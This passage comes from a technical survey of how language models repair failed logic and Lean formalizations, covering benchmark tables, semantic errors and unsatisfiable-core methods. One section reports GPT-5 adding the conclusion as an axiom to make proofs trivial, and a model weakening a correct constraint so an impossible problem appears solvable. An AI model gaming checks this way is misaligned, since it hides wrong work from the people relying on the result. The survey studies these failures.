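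| PrOntoQA | 74.0 → 88.2 | 97.0 → 97.3 | 71.8 | 85.8 | 95.8 |
| ProofWriter | 90.0 → 92.3 | 95.7 → 95.7 | 86.2 | 88.3 | 93.8 |
| FOLIO | 71.6 → 89.2 | 80.8 → 80.6 | 57.8 | 71.9 | 78.4 |
| LogicalDeduction | 93.3 → 93.7 | 89.6 → 89.7 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 88.7 |
| AR-LSAT | 60.2 → 81.8 | 84.3 → 78.2 | 50.8 | 64.0 | 68.4 |

(For PrOntoQA and FOLIO with syntax repair, Callewaert and colleagues print totals of 86.8 and 74. Those don't match the product of their own two rates, which the table gives instead.)

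Syntax repair added nearly 9 points on average, much more than Logic-LM's net gain. But the 9-point figure was measured without a fallback, so it counts every right answer from a repaired program as a gain. Measured the same way, Logic-LM with GPT-4 gained 4.3 points on FOLIO and 3.8 on AR-LSAT.

VERUS-LM also had more to repair than Logic-LM. Logic-LM's prompts contain examples from each dataset, and all of GPT-4's PrOntoQA programs ran on the first try. VERUS-LM uses one generic prompt for every dataset, and 26% of its PrOntoQA programs failed at first. Its repair loop partly makes up for the missing examples. This helps anyone who doesn't want to write a new prompt for each kind of question, but VERUS-LM's gain is a poor guide to how much repair would add to a system with a well-fitted prompt.

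Falling back on chain-of-thought prompting would have produced much of the same gain. By the formula above, about 99% of the PrOntoQA programs fixed by syntax repair gave the right answer. GPT-4 answers 98.8% of that dataset correctly with chain-of-thought prompting, so if Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well, the 14-point gain would shrink to almost nothing. On the same assumption, the net gain would be 1.6 points on FOLIO and 5.6 on AR-LSAT. These figures are rough because they use GPT-4's fallback scores in place of Gemini's.

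Callewaert and colleagues conclude that a program that needed syntax repair was about as likely to be right as one that ran on the first try. This fits four of the datasets, but on AR-LSAT the formula gives 61% for repaired programs and 84% for the others. Contradiction repair allowed more programs to run, but only about 26% of these additional programs were right on AR-LSAT, where guessing gets 20%.

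With both kinds of repair, VERUS-LM reached 68.4% on AR-LSAT. Callewaert and colleagues compare this with 23.4% for Logic-LM, which excludes Logic-LM's fallback. With the fallback but no repair, Logic-LM scored 43.0%. VERUS-LM's first drafts already scored 50.8%, so it was ahead even without repair. The comparison can't separate the effects of VERUS-LM's newer model, richer language and different prompts.

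### When repair lowers accuracy

Repair lowers overall accuracy whenever the fallback would have been more accurate than the repaired programs. This can realistically happen with small open models. In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) tested five of them, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on FOLIO. Chain-of-thought prompting beat LINC's combination of translation and Prover9 with every model. The gap was widest for Gemma 3 12B, at 77% against 57%. If repaired programs were right 57% of the time and chain-of-thought prompting was right 77% of the time on the same problems, a system would get about two fewer right answers for every ten programs it repaired instead of falling back. Stronger models don't always give the solver an advantage either. On 77 constraint and optimization problems, the solver pipeline in *From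 Errors to Proofs* (2026) was no more accurate than a strong chain-of-thought baseline.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a repair loop that used Prover9's error messages, a few sample corrections and up to three retries. More formulas ran, but accuracy fell, and they attribute the drop to additional semantic errors. They describe the test as preliminary and give no figures.

LINC's voting may have contributed. It translates each question ten times, discards the translations that Prover9 rejects and takes a majority vote among the rest. Translations that don't parse are therefore left out of the vote, but a bad repair can add them back as votes for a wrong answer. Suppose that four translations lead to the right answer, three lead to a wrong one and three don't parse. The right answer wins by 4 votes to 3. If repair gets the last three to run and they all lead to the same wrong answer, the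 right one loses by 6 to 4.

Bansal and colleagues' result only partly resembles Logic-LM's, although they present the two as similar. In Logic-LM, the share of questions that the solver answered correctly rose wherever repair changed anything, and only GPT-4's execution accuracy fell.

### Larger gains on harder puzzles

*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) reports the largest gains. Its system writes clingo programs, using the same instructions for every benchmark. The benchmarks include large logic-grid puzzles, unusual sudoku variants, a planning task with disguised names, and questions about rules with exceptions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

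| Model | Direct answer | clingo, no revisions | clingo, with revisions | Revisions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9 | 83.7 | 93.9 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.3 | 65.1 | 86.9 | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 63.4 | 36.6 | 82.3 | 1.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 81.9 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 45.0 | 5.43 |
| Average | 51.3 | 54.6 | 78.0 | 2.18 |

Revising the programs increased the solver's accuracy advantage over asking the model directly from only about 3 points to 27. For o4-mini, the first drafts scored far below the model's direct answers, but the revised programs scored far above them.

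These results are hard to compare with Logic-LM's. After each run, the model receives clingo's output and either accepts it or rewrites the program, so it can also revise a program that ran but gave a suspicious answer. The 23-point gain therefore combines the effects of repairing rejected programs and checking answers, and the formula for repaired programs doesn't apply.

Ishay and Lee's error counts suggest that much of the accuracy gain came from repairing syntax errors. They classified the faulty final programs that the four reasoning models (all but DeepSeek-V3) wrote for the grid puzzles and sudokus.

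| Fault in the final program | No revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 360 | 18 |
| Timeout | 17 | 9 |
| Runs, wrong answer | 117 | 127 |
| Unsatisfiable | 116 | 104 |

Total errors fell by 352, and syntax errors fell by 342. These counts don't show what happened to individual programs. Some that first failed to parse probably ran after repair but gave a wrong answer, while the model corrected others that had been wrong from the start. Ishay and Lee suggest that the syntax errors had been hiding semantic ones.

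The difficulty of the puzzles also explains part of the gain, because direct answers to hard puzzles are rarely correct. On the largest grids, twelve by twelve, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of the puzzles directly and all of them through clingo. The fallback's accuracy in the net-gain formula is therefore zero on these grids, so every correct repair is a net gain.

A repair loop can make programs worse if it is allowed to revise ones that already run. On questions about whether a conclusion holds in at least one possible solution, three of the five models were less accurate with revisions than without. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.5% to 93.8%, DeepSeek-R1 from 76.5% to 73.5%, and DeepSeek-V3 from 71.0% to 55.3%.

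### Whether better first drafts leave less to repair

They do, since a loop triggered by errors can only change programs that fail. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had GPT-5 write both formalizations and proofs in Lean for 203 FOLIO questions. Most compiled at the first attempt, and 98.2% did so after the permitted revisions. Among those that compiled, 85.3% gave the answer in the dataset. Further syntax repair could therefore add less than 2 points, while the compiled programs with a wrong answer made up more than 14% of all questions. (FOLIO's own faults account for some of these, since Kim and colleagues found questions with contradictory premises.)

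Ishay and Lee's results show the same pattern among the stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the best first drafts and gained 10 points from revision, compared with 22 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 46 for o4-mini. But DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the worst first drafts and needed the most revisions, gained only 13.5 points. Revision helps mid-strength models most because stronger models make fewer errors and weaker models are less able to correct theirs.

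Choosing a better prompt can improve accuracy more than repair does. In Beiser and Penz's comparison of prompts, GPT-4o-mini answered 42% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly when the example in the prompt used numbered predicates, and 96% when it used meaningful names and comments. With numbered predicates, only 14% of the programs failed to run, and about half of the rest were right. If a loop had repaired every failed program and half of those had also been right, accuracy would have risen by about 7 points, compared with 53 for the better example.

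In Ishay and Lee's tests with repair switched on, a guide to clingo's language of about 2,600 tokens raised average accuracy on the puzzle and planning benchmarks from 61.4% to 73.1%. A guide eight times as long raised it only to 70.0%.

On optimization and scheduling-like problems, where the model has to write a whole solver program, there are still errors to repair, but the gains are modest. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) studied model-written solvers for combinatorial problems, with up to four rounds of refinement. In three of four settings, refinement raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, almost entirely by fixing cases that had first crashed or broken the output format. In the fourth, which asked for heuristic solvers in Python, refinement corrected 89 cases but made 99 correct ones wrong. These figures leave out part of the benefit of repair, because they are measured from the earliest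 version that passed a trial run, and some of those versions had already been repaired.

All the models in Ishay and Lee's comparison, and GPT-5, date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models have appeared since, so first drafts probably fail less often now in languages with plenty of public code. Claude had no invalid programs left after repair, which *Know Your Limits* attributes to exposure to such code. Claude still misclassified 25.5% of the legal cases, and more rounds of error repair would not have changed those answers.

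Syntax repair can matter more when another check follows it. In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, a prover's feedback on failed proof steps guides later revisions. Removing syntax repair sharply reduced performance with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and only removing the detailed proof feedback had a comparable effect. The prover can't check a formalization that doesn't parse, so the model gets almost no information about errors in meaning.

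## How a repaired program can run and still be wrong

Of the 12 or so FOLIO programs that Logic-LM repaired with GPT-4, about 3 ran and gave a wrong answer. A repaired program can end up with the wrong meaning in three ways. The first draft may contain a semantic error that the repair does not fix, the rewrite that removes the syntax error may change the meaning, or the model may weaken or delete the part that triggered the error message.

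### A semantic error that outlasts the repair

The golf program, in which GPT-4 confused "above" with "below", ran at the first attempt. Suppose that GPT-4 had also misspelt one of the names:

```
Dan == 2
Dan > Eve       # should be Dan < Eve
Eve < Amy
Ammy < Eli      # unknown name
```

The tool reports the unknown name, the model corrects it, and the program runs. The error message doesn't mention the second line, so the mistake there remains and the answer is still wrong. If the model had left the misspelled name alone, the fallback might have got the answer right.

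Kirtania and colleagues' improved version of Logic-LM also compares meanings. They found that it still does badly when the first draft is far from a correct formalization, because it works by editing that draft.

As a repair loop removes the errors that a solver can detect, a growing share of the remaining errors are in programs that run but are wrong. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) studied constraint problems spread over several turns of conversation. After a repair step aimed at contradictions, most of the remaining errors were in constraints that were satisfiable but wrong.

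### A rewrite that changes the meaning

Kirtania and colleagues show a FOLIO problem in which Logic-LM's repair fixed the syntax but turned "No young person teaches" into "all young people teach". Applied to the question about Rose, with the misplaced bracket from the earlier example, the repair looks like this:

```
Draft:      ∀x (Young(x)) → ¬Teaches(x)
Rewrite:    ∀x (Young(x) → Teaches(x))
```

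The repair put the bracket in the right place but dropped the "not". Since Rose is young, the premises now entail that she teaches, and Prover9 returns "true" when the correct answer is "false". It gives no warning because the formula is well-formed, the premises are consistent, and the proof is valid. This is worse than the faulty repair with a second quantifier, which at least led to "unknown".

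A model usually rewrites the whole formula instead of moving one bracket, so it can introduce a mistake in any symbol. Kirtania and colleagues say such mistranslations are common among failed repairs, but they don't count them. They attribute the mistranslations partly to Logic-LM's rewrite prompt, which doesn't include the problem statement.

### Dropping the part that caused the complaint

The easiest way to stop an error message is often to remove what caused it. Logic-LM's example of a good correction nearly does this by replacing Subway's numerical rating with the predicate GreaterThanNine(subway). That does no harm if no other premise uses the number. But suppose another premise says that every restaurant rated above 8 is popular. A reader would conclude that Subway is popular, but the prover has no premise connecting GreaterThanNine to a rating above 8, so it returns "unknown".

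A model has many opportunities to write Lean code that compiles but is wrong, because it is usually asked to write only the statement of a theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. *Sage* (2026), which presents a system for translating theorems into Lean, warns that a draft can drop a critical hypothesis or make the claim trivial and still pass Lean's type check.

*Beyond Compilation* includes two examples from an agent that used Lean's error messages. One is a textbook theorem that gives two conditions under which a complex function has a logarithm. The function must never be zero, and it must map every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. In the agent's version, the second condition requires only that some shrinkable loop exist, without connecting it to the original one. A loop that stays at a single point always qualifies, so the condition excludes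 nothing. This makes the agent's version false, because f(z) = z is never zero on the plane without the origin but has no logarithm there.

The other example concerns a set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses, and therefore contains the identity matrix. The agent left out the assumption that the matrices have inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Neither final statement shows whether the fault came from a repair or was in the first draft.

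A weakened hypothesis is particularly hard to notice if the theorem remains provable. *The Faithfulness Gap* points out that later proofs can then use the theorem as a lemma, even though nobody meant to add that version to the library.

Kim and colleagues offer more direct evidence that failed attempts encourage such changes. In one of their experiments, GPT-5 received a finished Lean formalization and was supposed to add only the proof, with up to three attempts. In 107 of 909 runs, it also added axioms. In 59 of the 105 cases they analyzed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself, which makes the proof trivial. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not others, the runs with added axioms took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the rest. This difference is consistent with GPT-5 first trying to prove the conclusion from the given axioms and changing the axioms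 when that fails.

The setup probably encouraged forced proofs, because GPT-5 could not go back and correct the formalization. Kim and colleagues found little sign of them when the same model wrote the formalization and proof together. They told the model which answer to prove, and in one condition hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. When it couldn't find a proof, it mostly reported failure. Without the hint, and leaving out questions with faulty data, it never proved both a conclusion and its opposite on FOLIO. With the hint, it did so on 4 of the 203 questions.

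An error message that reports only that constraints conflict can have a similar effect. *From Errors to Proofs* describes a model that responded to such a message by weakening a correct constraint until an impossible problem appeared to have a solution.

### Counting the wrong repairs

Measuring how often repaired formalizations are wrong requires judging their meaning before and after repair. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (Dai, Yan and Lin, 2026) did this for 186 problems from undergraduate mathematics textbooks. DeepSeek V4-Pro translated each problem into a Lean statement, either in a single attempt or with up to three retries guided by Lean's error messages. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether each statement meant the same as the dataset's reference version. For statements that Lean had rejected, Claude judged whether they would be equivalent once the error was fixed.

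| Method | Accepted, right meaning | Accepted, wrong meaning | Rejected, right meaning | Rejected, wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 95 | 16 | 61 | 14 |
| Up to three retries | 131 | 10 | 41 | 4 |

With retries, the share of statements that Lean accepted rose from 59.7% to 75.8%, and the share that were also judged correct rose from 51.1% to 70.4%. Of the 75 rejected statements, 61 had the right meaning, so DeepSeek V4-Pro struggled mainly with Lean rather than with the mathematics.

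The next table matches each problem's result from the single attempt with its result after retries. This shows what happened to the rejected statements, which the totals alone don't show. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Result of the single attempt | Then accepted, right | Then accepted, wrong | Then rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, right (95) | 92 | 3 | 0 |
| Accepted, wrong (16) | 14 | 2 | 0 |
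| Rejected, right (61) | 23 | 1 | 37 |
| Rejected, wrong (14) | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Of the 30 statements Lean newly accepted, 5 (about one in six) had the wrong meaning. The rate was similar among statements accepted at the single attempt, where 16 of 111 (about one in seven) had the wrong meaning.

Four of the five wrong statements came from problems whose rejected version already had the wrong meaning, and only one came from the 24 problems whose rejected version had been right. This suggests that repair rarely introduces a semantic error but usually leaves an existing one uncorrected.

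The numbers are very small, though. Five out of 30 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 34%, and moving one or two statements between columns would change the comparison. Dai and colleagues also tested a variant in which the model fills in a structured record and a fixed script turns it into Lean. In that variant, 89 of the 94 statements accepted at once were right (95%), as were 40 of the 46 accepted after repair (87%). That difference could easily be due to chance.

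The results also depend on the model that judged them. Dai and colleagues scored the same statements with a second method, which measures how similar a statement's structure is to that of the reference. By this measure, 44.1% of the statements were correct both with and without retries. Dai and colleagues argue that the structural measure penalizes harmless rewrites, and they give a case in which it scored two notations for the same function type as only 14% similar. That example is convincing, but no human expert checked the verdicts on which the two methods disagreed. The reported 95% precision means that Claude accepted 95% of the statements that the structural measure had accepted, but it doesn't show how often Claude was right about the others.

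The reference versions contain mistakes too. According to Dai and colleagues, both statements that stayed in the "accepted, wrong" group translated the textbook correctly but differed from a faulty reference. One of these problems asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is never a whole number, but the reference adds the same fraction n times.

### The 14 "rescued" statements

Dai and colleagues also report that retries "rescued" 14 of the 16 statements that Lean had accepted with the wrong meaning. Error messages can't explain this, because Lean raised no errors on those statements.

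They describe this as turnover among the semantic errors but don't give a cause. The runs with retries may have started from different first drafts. The model ran at temperature 0, which should give the same output for the same prompt, but the prompts may have differed, and hosted models can vary slightly even at that setting. Alternatively, Claude may have judged the same or nearly the same statement differently the second time.

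Between the two runs, 14 statements changed from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. If random variation in the drafts or the verdicts were the only cause, changes in either direction would be about equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 80 times. The split suggests a consistent difference between the runs, such as a better prompt, but doesn't show what that difference is.

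Another of their methods supports the explanation that new drafts were enough. It samples four translations and keeps the first one that Lean accepts, so the model never sees an error message. This method "rescued" 11 of the same 16 statements. Overall, Lean accepted 76.3% of its statements, and 70.4% of all statements were both accepted and judged correct, the same share as with retrying. Of the 75 statements that Lean had first rejected, sampling got 27 correct and retrying got 25.

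The error messages had no measurable advantage over repeated sampling without them. The repair loop may still need fewer model calls, since it can stop at the first success. If the 111 statements that compiled in the single attempt also compile on the first try in the loop, the loop needs at most 411 calls, while sampling always needs 744.

The "rescues" also affect how much of the improvement to credit to repair. The number of correct statements rose by 36, with 25 coming from rejected statements and a net 11 from statements that had already compiled. Feedback can therefore account for at most 13 of the 19 points gained, and the result with four samples suggests it may account for fewer.

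### Results with human reviewers

*Beyond Compilation* includes the human check that Dai and colleagues' study lacks, and its results are less favorable to repair. It tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 on 227 university-level statements. Two language models compared each Lean statement with the original text, and the statement passed only if both scored it at least 9 out of 10.

Giving the agent Lean's error messages, with no other tools, raised the number of statements that compiled from 54 to 203, and the number that also passed the judges' check of meaning from 45 to 127. Of the 149 additional statements that compiled, 67 (45%) failed that check. The share of compiling statements that failed it rose from 17% to 37%.

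Human reviewers then examined output from a version of the agent that could also search Mathlib and request drafts from a specialist model. The judges had rejected 67 of its 198 compiling statements, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed 54 of those rejections, so at least 27% of the compiling statements were wrong. If reviewers had confirmed the same proportion of rejections for the agent with only error messages, about 36% of its additional statements would have been wrong, compared with one in six for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

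Several differences could explain this gap. GPT-5.2 compiled only 24% of its statements in one attempt, compared with 60% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the loop had to repair many more drafts. The agent could take up to 24 steps instead of three retries. Its run ended as soon as Lean accepted a statement. The prompt told it to check the meaning first, but the software didn't enforce this.

Long runs were less likely to produce a faithful statement. In the versions of the agent that received error messages, 82.9% of the runs that took one or two steps produced a faithful statement, but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24 steps did. This doesn't mean that each further repair made the statement worse, because hard statements take longer and the figures count a run that never compiled as unfaithful.

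Translations by newer models may need much less repair. In October 2026, the same group had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the statements in a single attempt without tools. Lean accepted 94% and 96% of their statements, respectively, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, rejected 54 of the accepted ones. A review by two other model runs classified only 4 of those 54 as real translation errors. Nobody reviewed the statements that GPT-5.2 had passed, and the textbooks are public, so both models may have been trained on them. Still, the high error rates of GPT-5.2's agent probably overstate how often these models mistranslate textbook mathematics.

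A lower rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer semantic errors. Dai and colleagues found that Lean rejected 23% of DeepSeek V4-Pro's first attempts on olympiad problems, which need simpler Lean types, compared with 40% on the textbook problems. The share that compiled with the wrong meaning was nearly the same, at 10% for the olympiad problems and 9% for the textbook problems.

### Why answer accuracy hides semantic errors

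Most work on Logic-LM and similar systems scores only the final answer. This is easy and needs no judge, but a wrong formula can still produce the right answer.

Kim and colleagues describe a FOLIO question on which the worse translation scored better. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. The dataset's answer is "true", but deriving it requires a rule that connects Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already said "in the last summer Olympics". This made the premise and conclusion identical, so the proof was trivial and the answer counted as correct. GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate, as in the text, and answered "uncertain", which counted as wrong.

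A simple calculation gives an idea of how much luck can add. Write q for the share of running programs that are faithful, and g for the chance that an unfaithful program gives the right answer anyway. If faithful programs always give the right answer, execution accuracy is

a = q + (1 − q) × g

and therefore

q = (a − g) / (1 − g)

Before repair, 80.4% of GPT-4's running programs on FOLIO gave the right answer. With three possible answers, a wrong program has about a one in three chance (g) of giving the right answer by luck, so the share of programs that are correct translations (q) is (0.804 − 0.333) / 0.667, or about 71%. Of the repaired programs, 73% gave the right answer, so q is only about 60%, though this estimate rests on about 12 programs. Luck adds more to the score of the repaired programs because more of them are wrong. On questions with a numerical answer, g is close to zero,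 so answer accuracy is a much better measure of translation.

The calculation fails if faithful programs sometimes give the "wrong" answer, as GPT-5's did on the Olympic question, and this happens often enough to matter. In experiments where one model wrote both the formalization and the proof, Kim and colleagues collected 124 cases where the model proved a definite answer that disagreed with the dataset. A judging model found the formalization faithful in 95 of them. Some of these disagreements come from faults in the datasets.

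Answer accuracy can therefore overstate or understate translation quality, and the score alone doesn't show which. It is still the right measure for someone who only wants correct answers.

### Why many mistranslations end in "uncertain"

The table shows how typical translation errors affect the verdict on the question about Rose, which should be "false". Each example introduces one of nine kinds of error from Kim and colleagues' classification into the correct formalization. The examples and verdicts are worked out by hand.

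| Error | Faulty version | Verdict on "Rose teaches" |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed rule | ∀x (¬Teaches(x) → Young(x)) | unknown |
| Wrong quantifier | ∃x (Young(x) ∧ ¬Teaches(x)) | unknown |
| Wrong scope | (∀x Young(x)) → (∀x ¬Teaches(x)) | unknown |
| Wrong predicate | ∀x (Student(x) → ¬Teaches(x)) | unknown |
| Wrong individual | Young(jerry) instead of Young(rose) | unknown |
| Missing premise | Young(rose) left out | unknown |
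| Wrong connective | ∀x (Young(x) ∧ ¬Teaches(x)) | false |
| Missing condition | ∀x ¬Teaches(x) | false |
| Missing negation | ∀x (Young(x) → Teaches(x)) | true |

Six of the nine errors lead to "unknown". Each step of a proof has to use the same predicates and individuals as the step before it. Most errors break this connection, so the premises prove neither the conclusion nor its opposite. An error gives a wrong definite answer only if it leaves a complete proof of the opposite conclusion, and here only the missing negation does.

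Two errors give the correct verdict for the wrong reason. The version with the wrong connective means that everyone is young and nobody teaches, and the one with the missing condition means that nobody teaches at all. Anyone who scored only the answer would count both as correct translations.

Pan and colleagues give an example of an error that breaks a chain in this way. For a problem about the eastern wild turkey, GPT-4 needed a predicate, EasternWildTurkey, that could apply to any bird. It instead wrote WildTurkey(eastern), which treats "eastern" as the name of an individual. The formula is valid by itself but doesn't connect properly with the others. A missing background fact has the same effect. For example, the formalization about *Walden* omitted that Harry is a person.

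Kim and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When GPT-5 wrote both formalization and proof for the FOLIO questions, about 29 of the programs that compiled in each run gave wrong answers. Of these, 7 gave the wrong definite answer, and 22, about three-quarters, gave "uncertain" where the dataset has "true" or "false". These counts are calculated from averages over three runs. DeepSeek-R1's errors divide in almost the same way. On a second dataset, where every correct answer is "yes" or "no", GPT-5 answered "uncertain" 26.5% of the time but gave only 4 wrong definite answers in total across three runs of 100 questions.

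These answers also have causes other than mistranslation. In this experiment the model had to write the proof as well, and it could miss one that existed. Some of the datasets' answers also depend on common knowledge that the premises leave out.

"Uncertain" is the correct answer to 34% of the FOLIO questions that Kim and colleagues used, so a broken formalization that yields "uncertain" is still right about a third of the time. On multiple-choice questions such as those in AR-LSAT and LogicalDeduction, "uncertain" isn't an option, so a mistranslated program that selects an answer is more likely to select a wrong one, as the golf program did.

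### What the program reveals about the model's reading

A repaired program is reasonable evidence of how the model interpreted the question when the program is right, but weak evidence when it is wrong, because the repair may have introduced the error. In the faulty repair of the Rose question, the first draft contained the "not". The model had evidently read "No young person teaches" as a negative statement, then dropped the negation while fixing a bracket. If the first draft had lacked the "not" and only needed another bracket, the final formula would have been identical. A reader needs the earlier drafts to distinguish a misreading from a bad repair.

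The model's reasoning can also differ from its program. On the Olympic question, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that reading the premise as a statement about the event "would make the theorem trivial", but then used that reading. In another of Kim and colleagues' cases, DeepSeek-R1 formalized a design by Max as a design that Max adores. It wrote about the substitution in its reasoning and concluded "uncertain" there, but its final answer was "true".

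Even when a repaired program is correct, the model may misread the same sentence the next time. Kim and colleagues found that a model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" with "there is" in one run and "for every" in another. In *Beyond Compilation*, when the agent could search Mathlib as well as read error messages, 30 statements became faithful and 25 became unfaithful. The number of faithful statements rose only from 127 to 132 out of 227, although about a quarter of the individual results changed.

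## Repair when the solver finds a contradiction

A solver reports that a program is unsatisfiable both when the model has mistranslated a problem that has a solution and when it has correctly translated a problem that has none. Xie (2026) calls these cases "formulation infeasibility" and "problem infeasibility" in *ORPilot*, a system that writes optimization models for businesses. For example, a solver may find a production plan impossible because the model got a capacity limit wrong or because the factory really can't fill its orders.

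When the solver finds a contradiction, either the language model mistranslated the problem and should rewrite the formalization, or the problem is impossible and the system should report that. ORPilot always asks for a rewrite. If the problem is impossible, no faithful rewrite can solve it, so the loop runs out of rounds and fails. Xie treats this as wasted time and money. Worse, the language model may drop a real requirement, and the system then presents a plan that violates it. SatLM abstains when the solver finds a contradiction, so it doesn't have to choose between rewriting and reporting that the problem is impossible.

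A bare verdict of "unsatisfiable" is not much help for repair, even when the translation must be wrong. The grid puzzles and sudokus in Ishay and Lee's tests have solutions, so every unsatisfiable program was a mistranslation. Revision with clingo's ordinary output reduced the number of these programs only slightly. Ishay and Lee point out that the model can check a wrong answer against the puzzle, but an unsatisfiable program produces no answer to check. They suggest extracting the conflicting constraints, but leave that to future work.

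### Testing the background before the question

VERUS-LM makes the verdict easier to interpret by checking for contradictions early. Callewaert and colleagues use car insurance as an example, simplified here:

```
age(Ann) = 16
age(Brit) = 32
for every customer p:  applicant(p) → age(p) ≥ 18
```

These lines are satisfiable, for instance if Brit applies and Ann doesn't. One way to check whether Ann can apply is to add applicant(Ann), which makes the constraints unsatisfiable. This contradiction isn't an error, because it shows that Ann can't apply.

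VERUS-LM therefore tests the background knowledge before it adds any question. If the model had left out the condition and written that every customer is at least 18, the background alone would be contradictory, because Ann is 16. Callewaert and colleagues assume that a description of a domain is consistent, so they treat such a contradiction as a mistranslation. Their solver, IDP-Z3, returns a minimal set of conflicting statements, which here contains Ann's age and the faulty rule but not Brit's age. The model uses this set to revise its formalization. VERUS-LM then repeats the syntax and contradiction checks until neither finds a fault or the attempts run out.

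A system that uses a theorem prover has to check separately whether the premises contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so Prover9 could prove both that Rose teaches and that she doesn't. A system that tests only one of these conclusions would get a valid proof and no warning about the contradiction.

The assumption fails when the text is inconsistent. Callewaert and colleagues give fake news as an example, and conflicting witness statements would be another. A lawyer who checks a contract for clashing clauses wants to find the contradiction, but a repair loop would try to remove it. The assumption also fails when the question is whether the constraints can be satisfied, as in "Can six workers cover these shifts?", because there is then no background that must be consistent.

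VERUS-LM's repair may have failed on FOLIO too. Kim and colleagues found FOLIO questions with contradictory premises, but VERUS-LM ended up with a satisfiable formalization for every FOLIO question. If its test set included the contradictory questions, their formalizations must have left out or changed something in the text.

Callewaert and colleagues found that this step added about 6 points of accuracy on average in a system with no fallback. The table gives estimates of how often the newly satisfiable formalizations produced the right answer, using the same subtraction as for Logic-LM's repaired programs. The last column is GPT-4's chain-of-thought accuracy on the whole dataset, as a rough guide to what a fallback might have achieved.

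| Dataset | Made satisfiable | Right answers among these | Chain-of-thought, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | about 50 | 100% | 99% |
| LogicalDeduction | about 17 | 83% | 75% |
| ProofWriter | about 40 | 82% | 68% |
| FOLIO | about 22 | 60% | 71% |
| AR-LSAT | about 39 | 26% | 35% |

On FOLIO and AR-LSAT, a fallback would probably have done better than contradiction repair. Callewaert and colleagues say that contradictions typically arise when a text is hard to understand, which also makes them hard to fix. Their ablation doesn't test telling the model only that its formalization is unsatisfiable, so it doesn't show how much the minimal set itself contributed.

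### Finding a minimal unsatisfiable core

A program can be split into B, the parts that stay fixed, and C, the constraints under suspicion. A subset C\* of C is a minimal unsatisfiable core if B and C\* together are unsatisfiable, but removing any single constraint from C\* makes them satisfiable. Operations researchers usually call this an "irreducible infeasible subset", which *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) credits to Chinneck and Dravnieks in 1991. The commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX can compute one.

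The simplest method tries to delete each constraint in turn:

```
core = C
for each constraint c in C:
    if B with (core without c) is unsatisfiable:
        remove c from core
return core
```

The method removes each constraint c in turn and checks whether the remaining constraints still conflict. If they do, c isn't needed for the conflict and is deleted. If they are satisfiable, c stays. A constraint that stays never has to be tested again, because later deletions only shrink the set, and any subset of a satisfiable set is also satisfiable. The method therefore needs one solver call per constraint.

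The golf puzzle can serve as an example. Suppose that the model misread "Dan finished second" as "second from last". B states that the five golfers finished in five different places, numbered from 1, and C contains four constraints:

```
c1:  Dan == 4       # should be Dan == 2
c2:  Dan < Eve
c3:  Eve < Amy
c4:  Amy < Eli
```

Eve would have to finish fifth and Amy after her, so the program is unsatisfiable. The deletion method runs as follows.

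| Try without | Solver's verdict | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | Satisfiable: Dan, Eve, Amy, Eli, Rob | Keep c1 |
| c2 | Satisfiable: Eve, Amy, Eli, Dan, Rob | Keep c2 |
| c3 | Satisfiable: Amy, Eli, Rob, Dan, Eve | Keep c3 |
| c4 | Unsatisfiable | Delete c4 |

The core is c1, c2 and c3. It rules out c4 as a cause of this conflict but doesn't show which of the other three is wrong, since deleting any one of them would make the program run. Only a comparison with the puzzle shows that c1 is the mistake. The puzzle gives Dan's place, so the model has to replace 4 with 2 in c1 rather than delete it.

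A program can also contain more than one core. Suppose the model had added the correct line, Dan == 2, as c5 without removing c1. The method would then delete c2, c3 and c4, and return c1 and c5. If it tried c5 first, it would delete c5 and return c1, c2 and c3 as before. A minimal core is therefore not necessarily the smallest one, and the order in which the method tries the constraints affects which core the model receives. Bendík, Černá and Beneš (2017) note in *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* that the number of cores can grow exponentially, so listing them all is generally impractical. A repair that resolves one core may leave another for the next round.

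*Exploiting Symmetries in MUS Computation (Extended version)* (2024) describes a shortcut for large programs. After finding a program unsatisfiable, many solvers can return a set of conflicting constraints, which may not be minimal. The method can then delete all constraints outside that set at once instead of testing each one.

### Cores compared with plain messages

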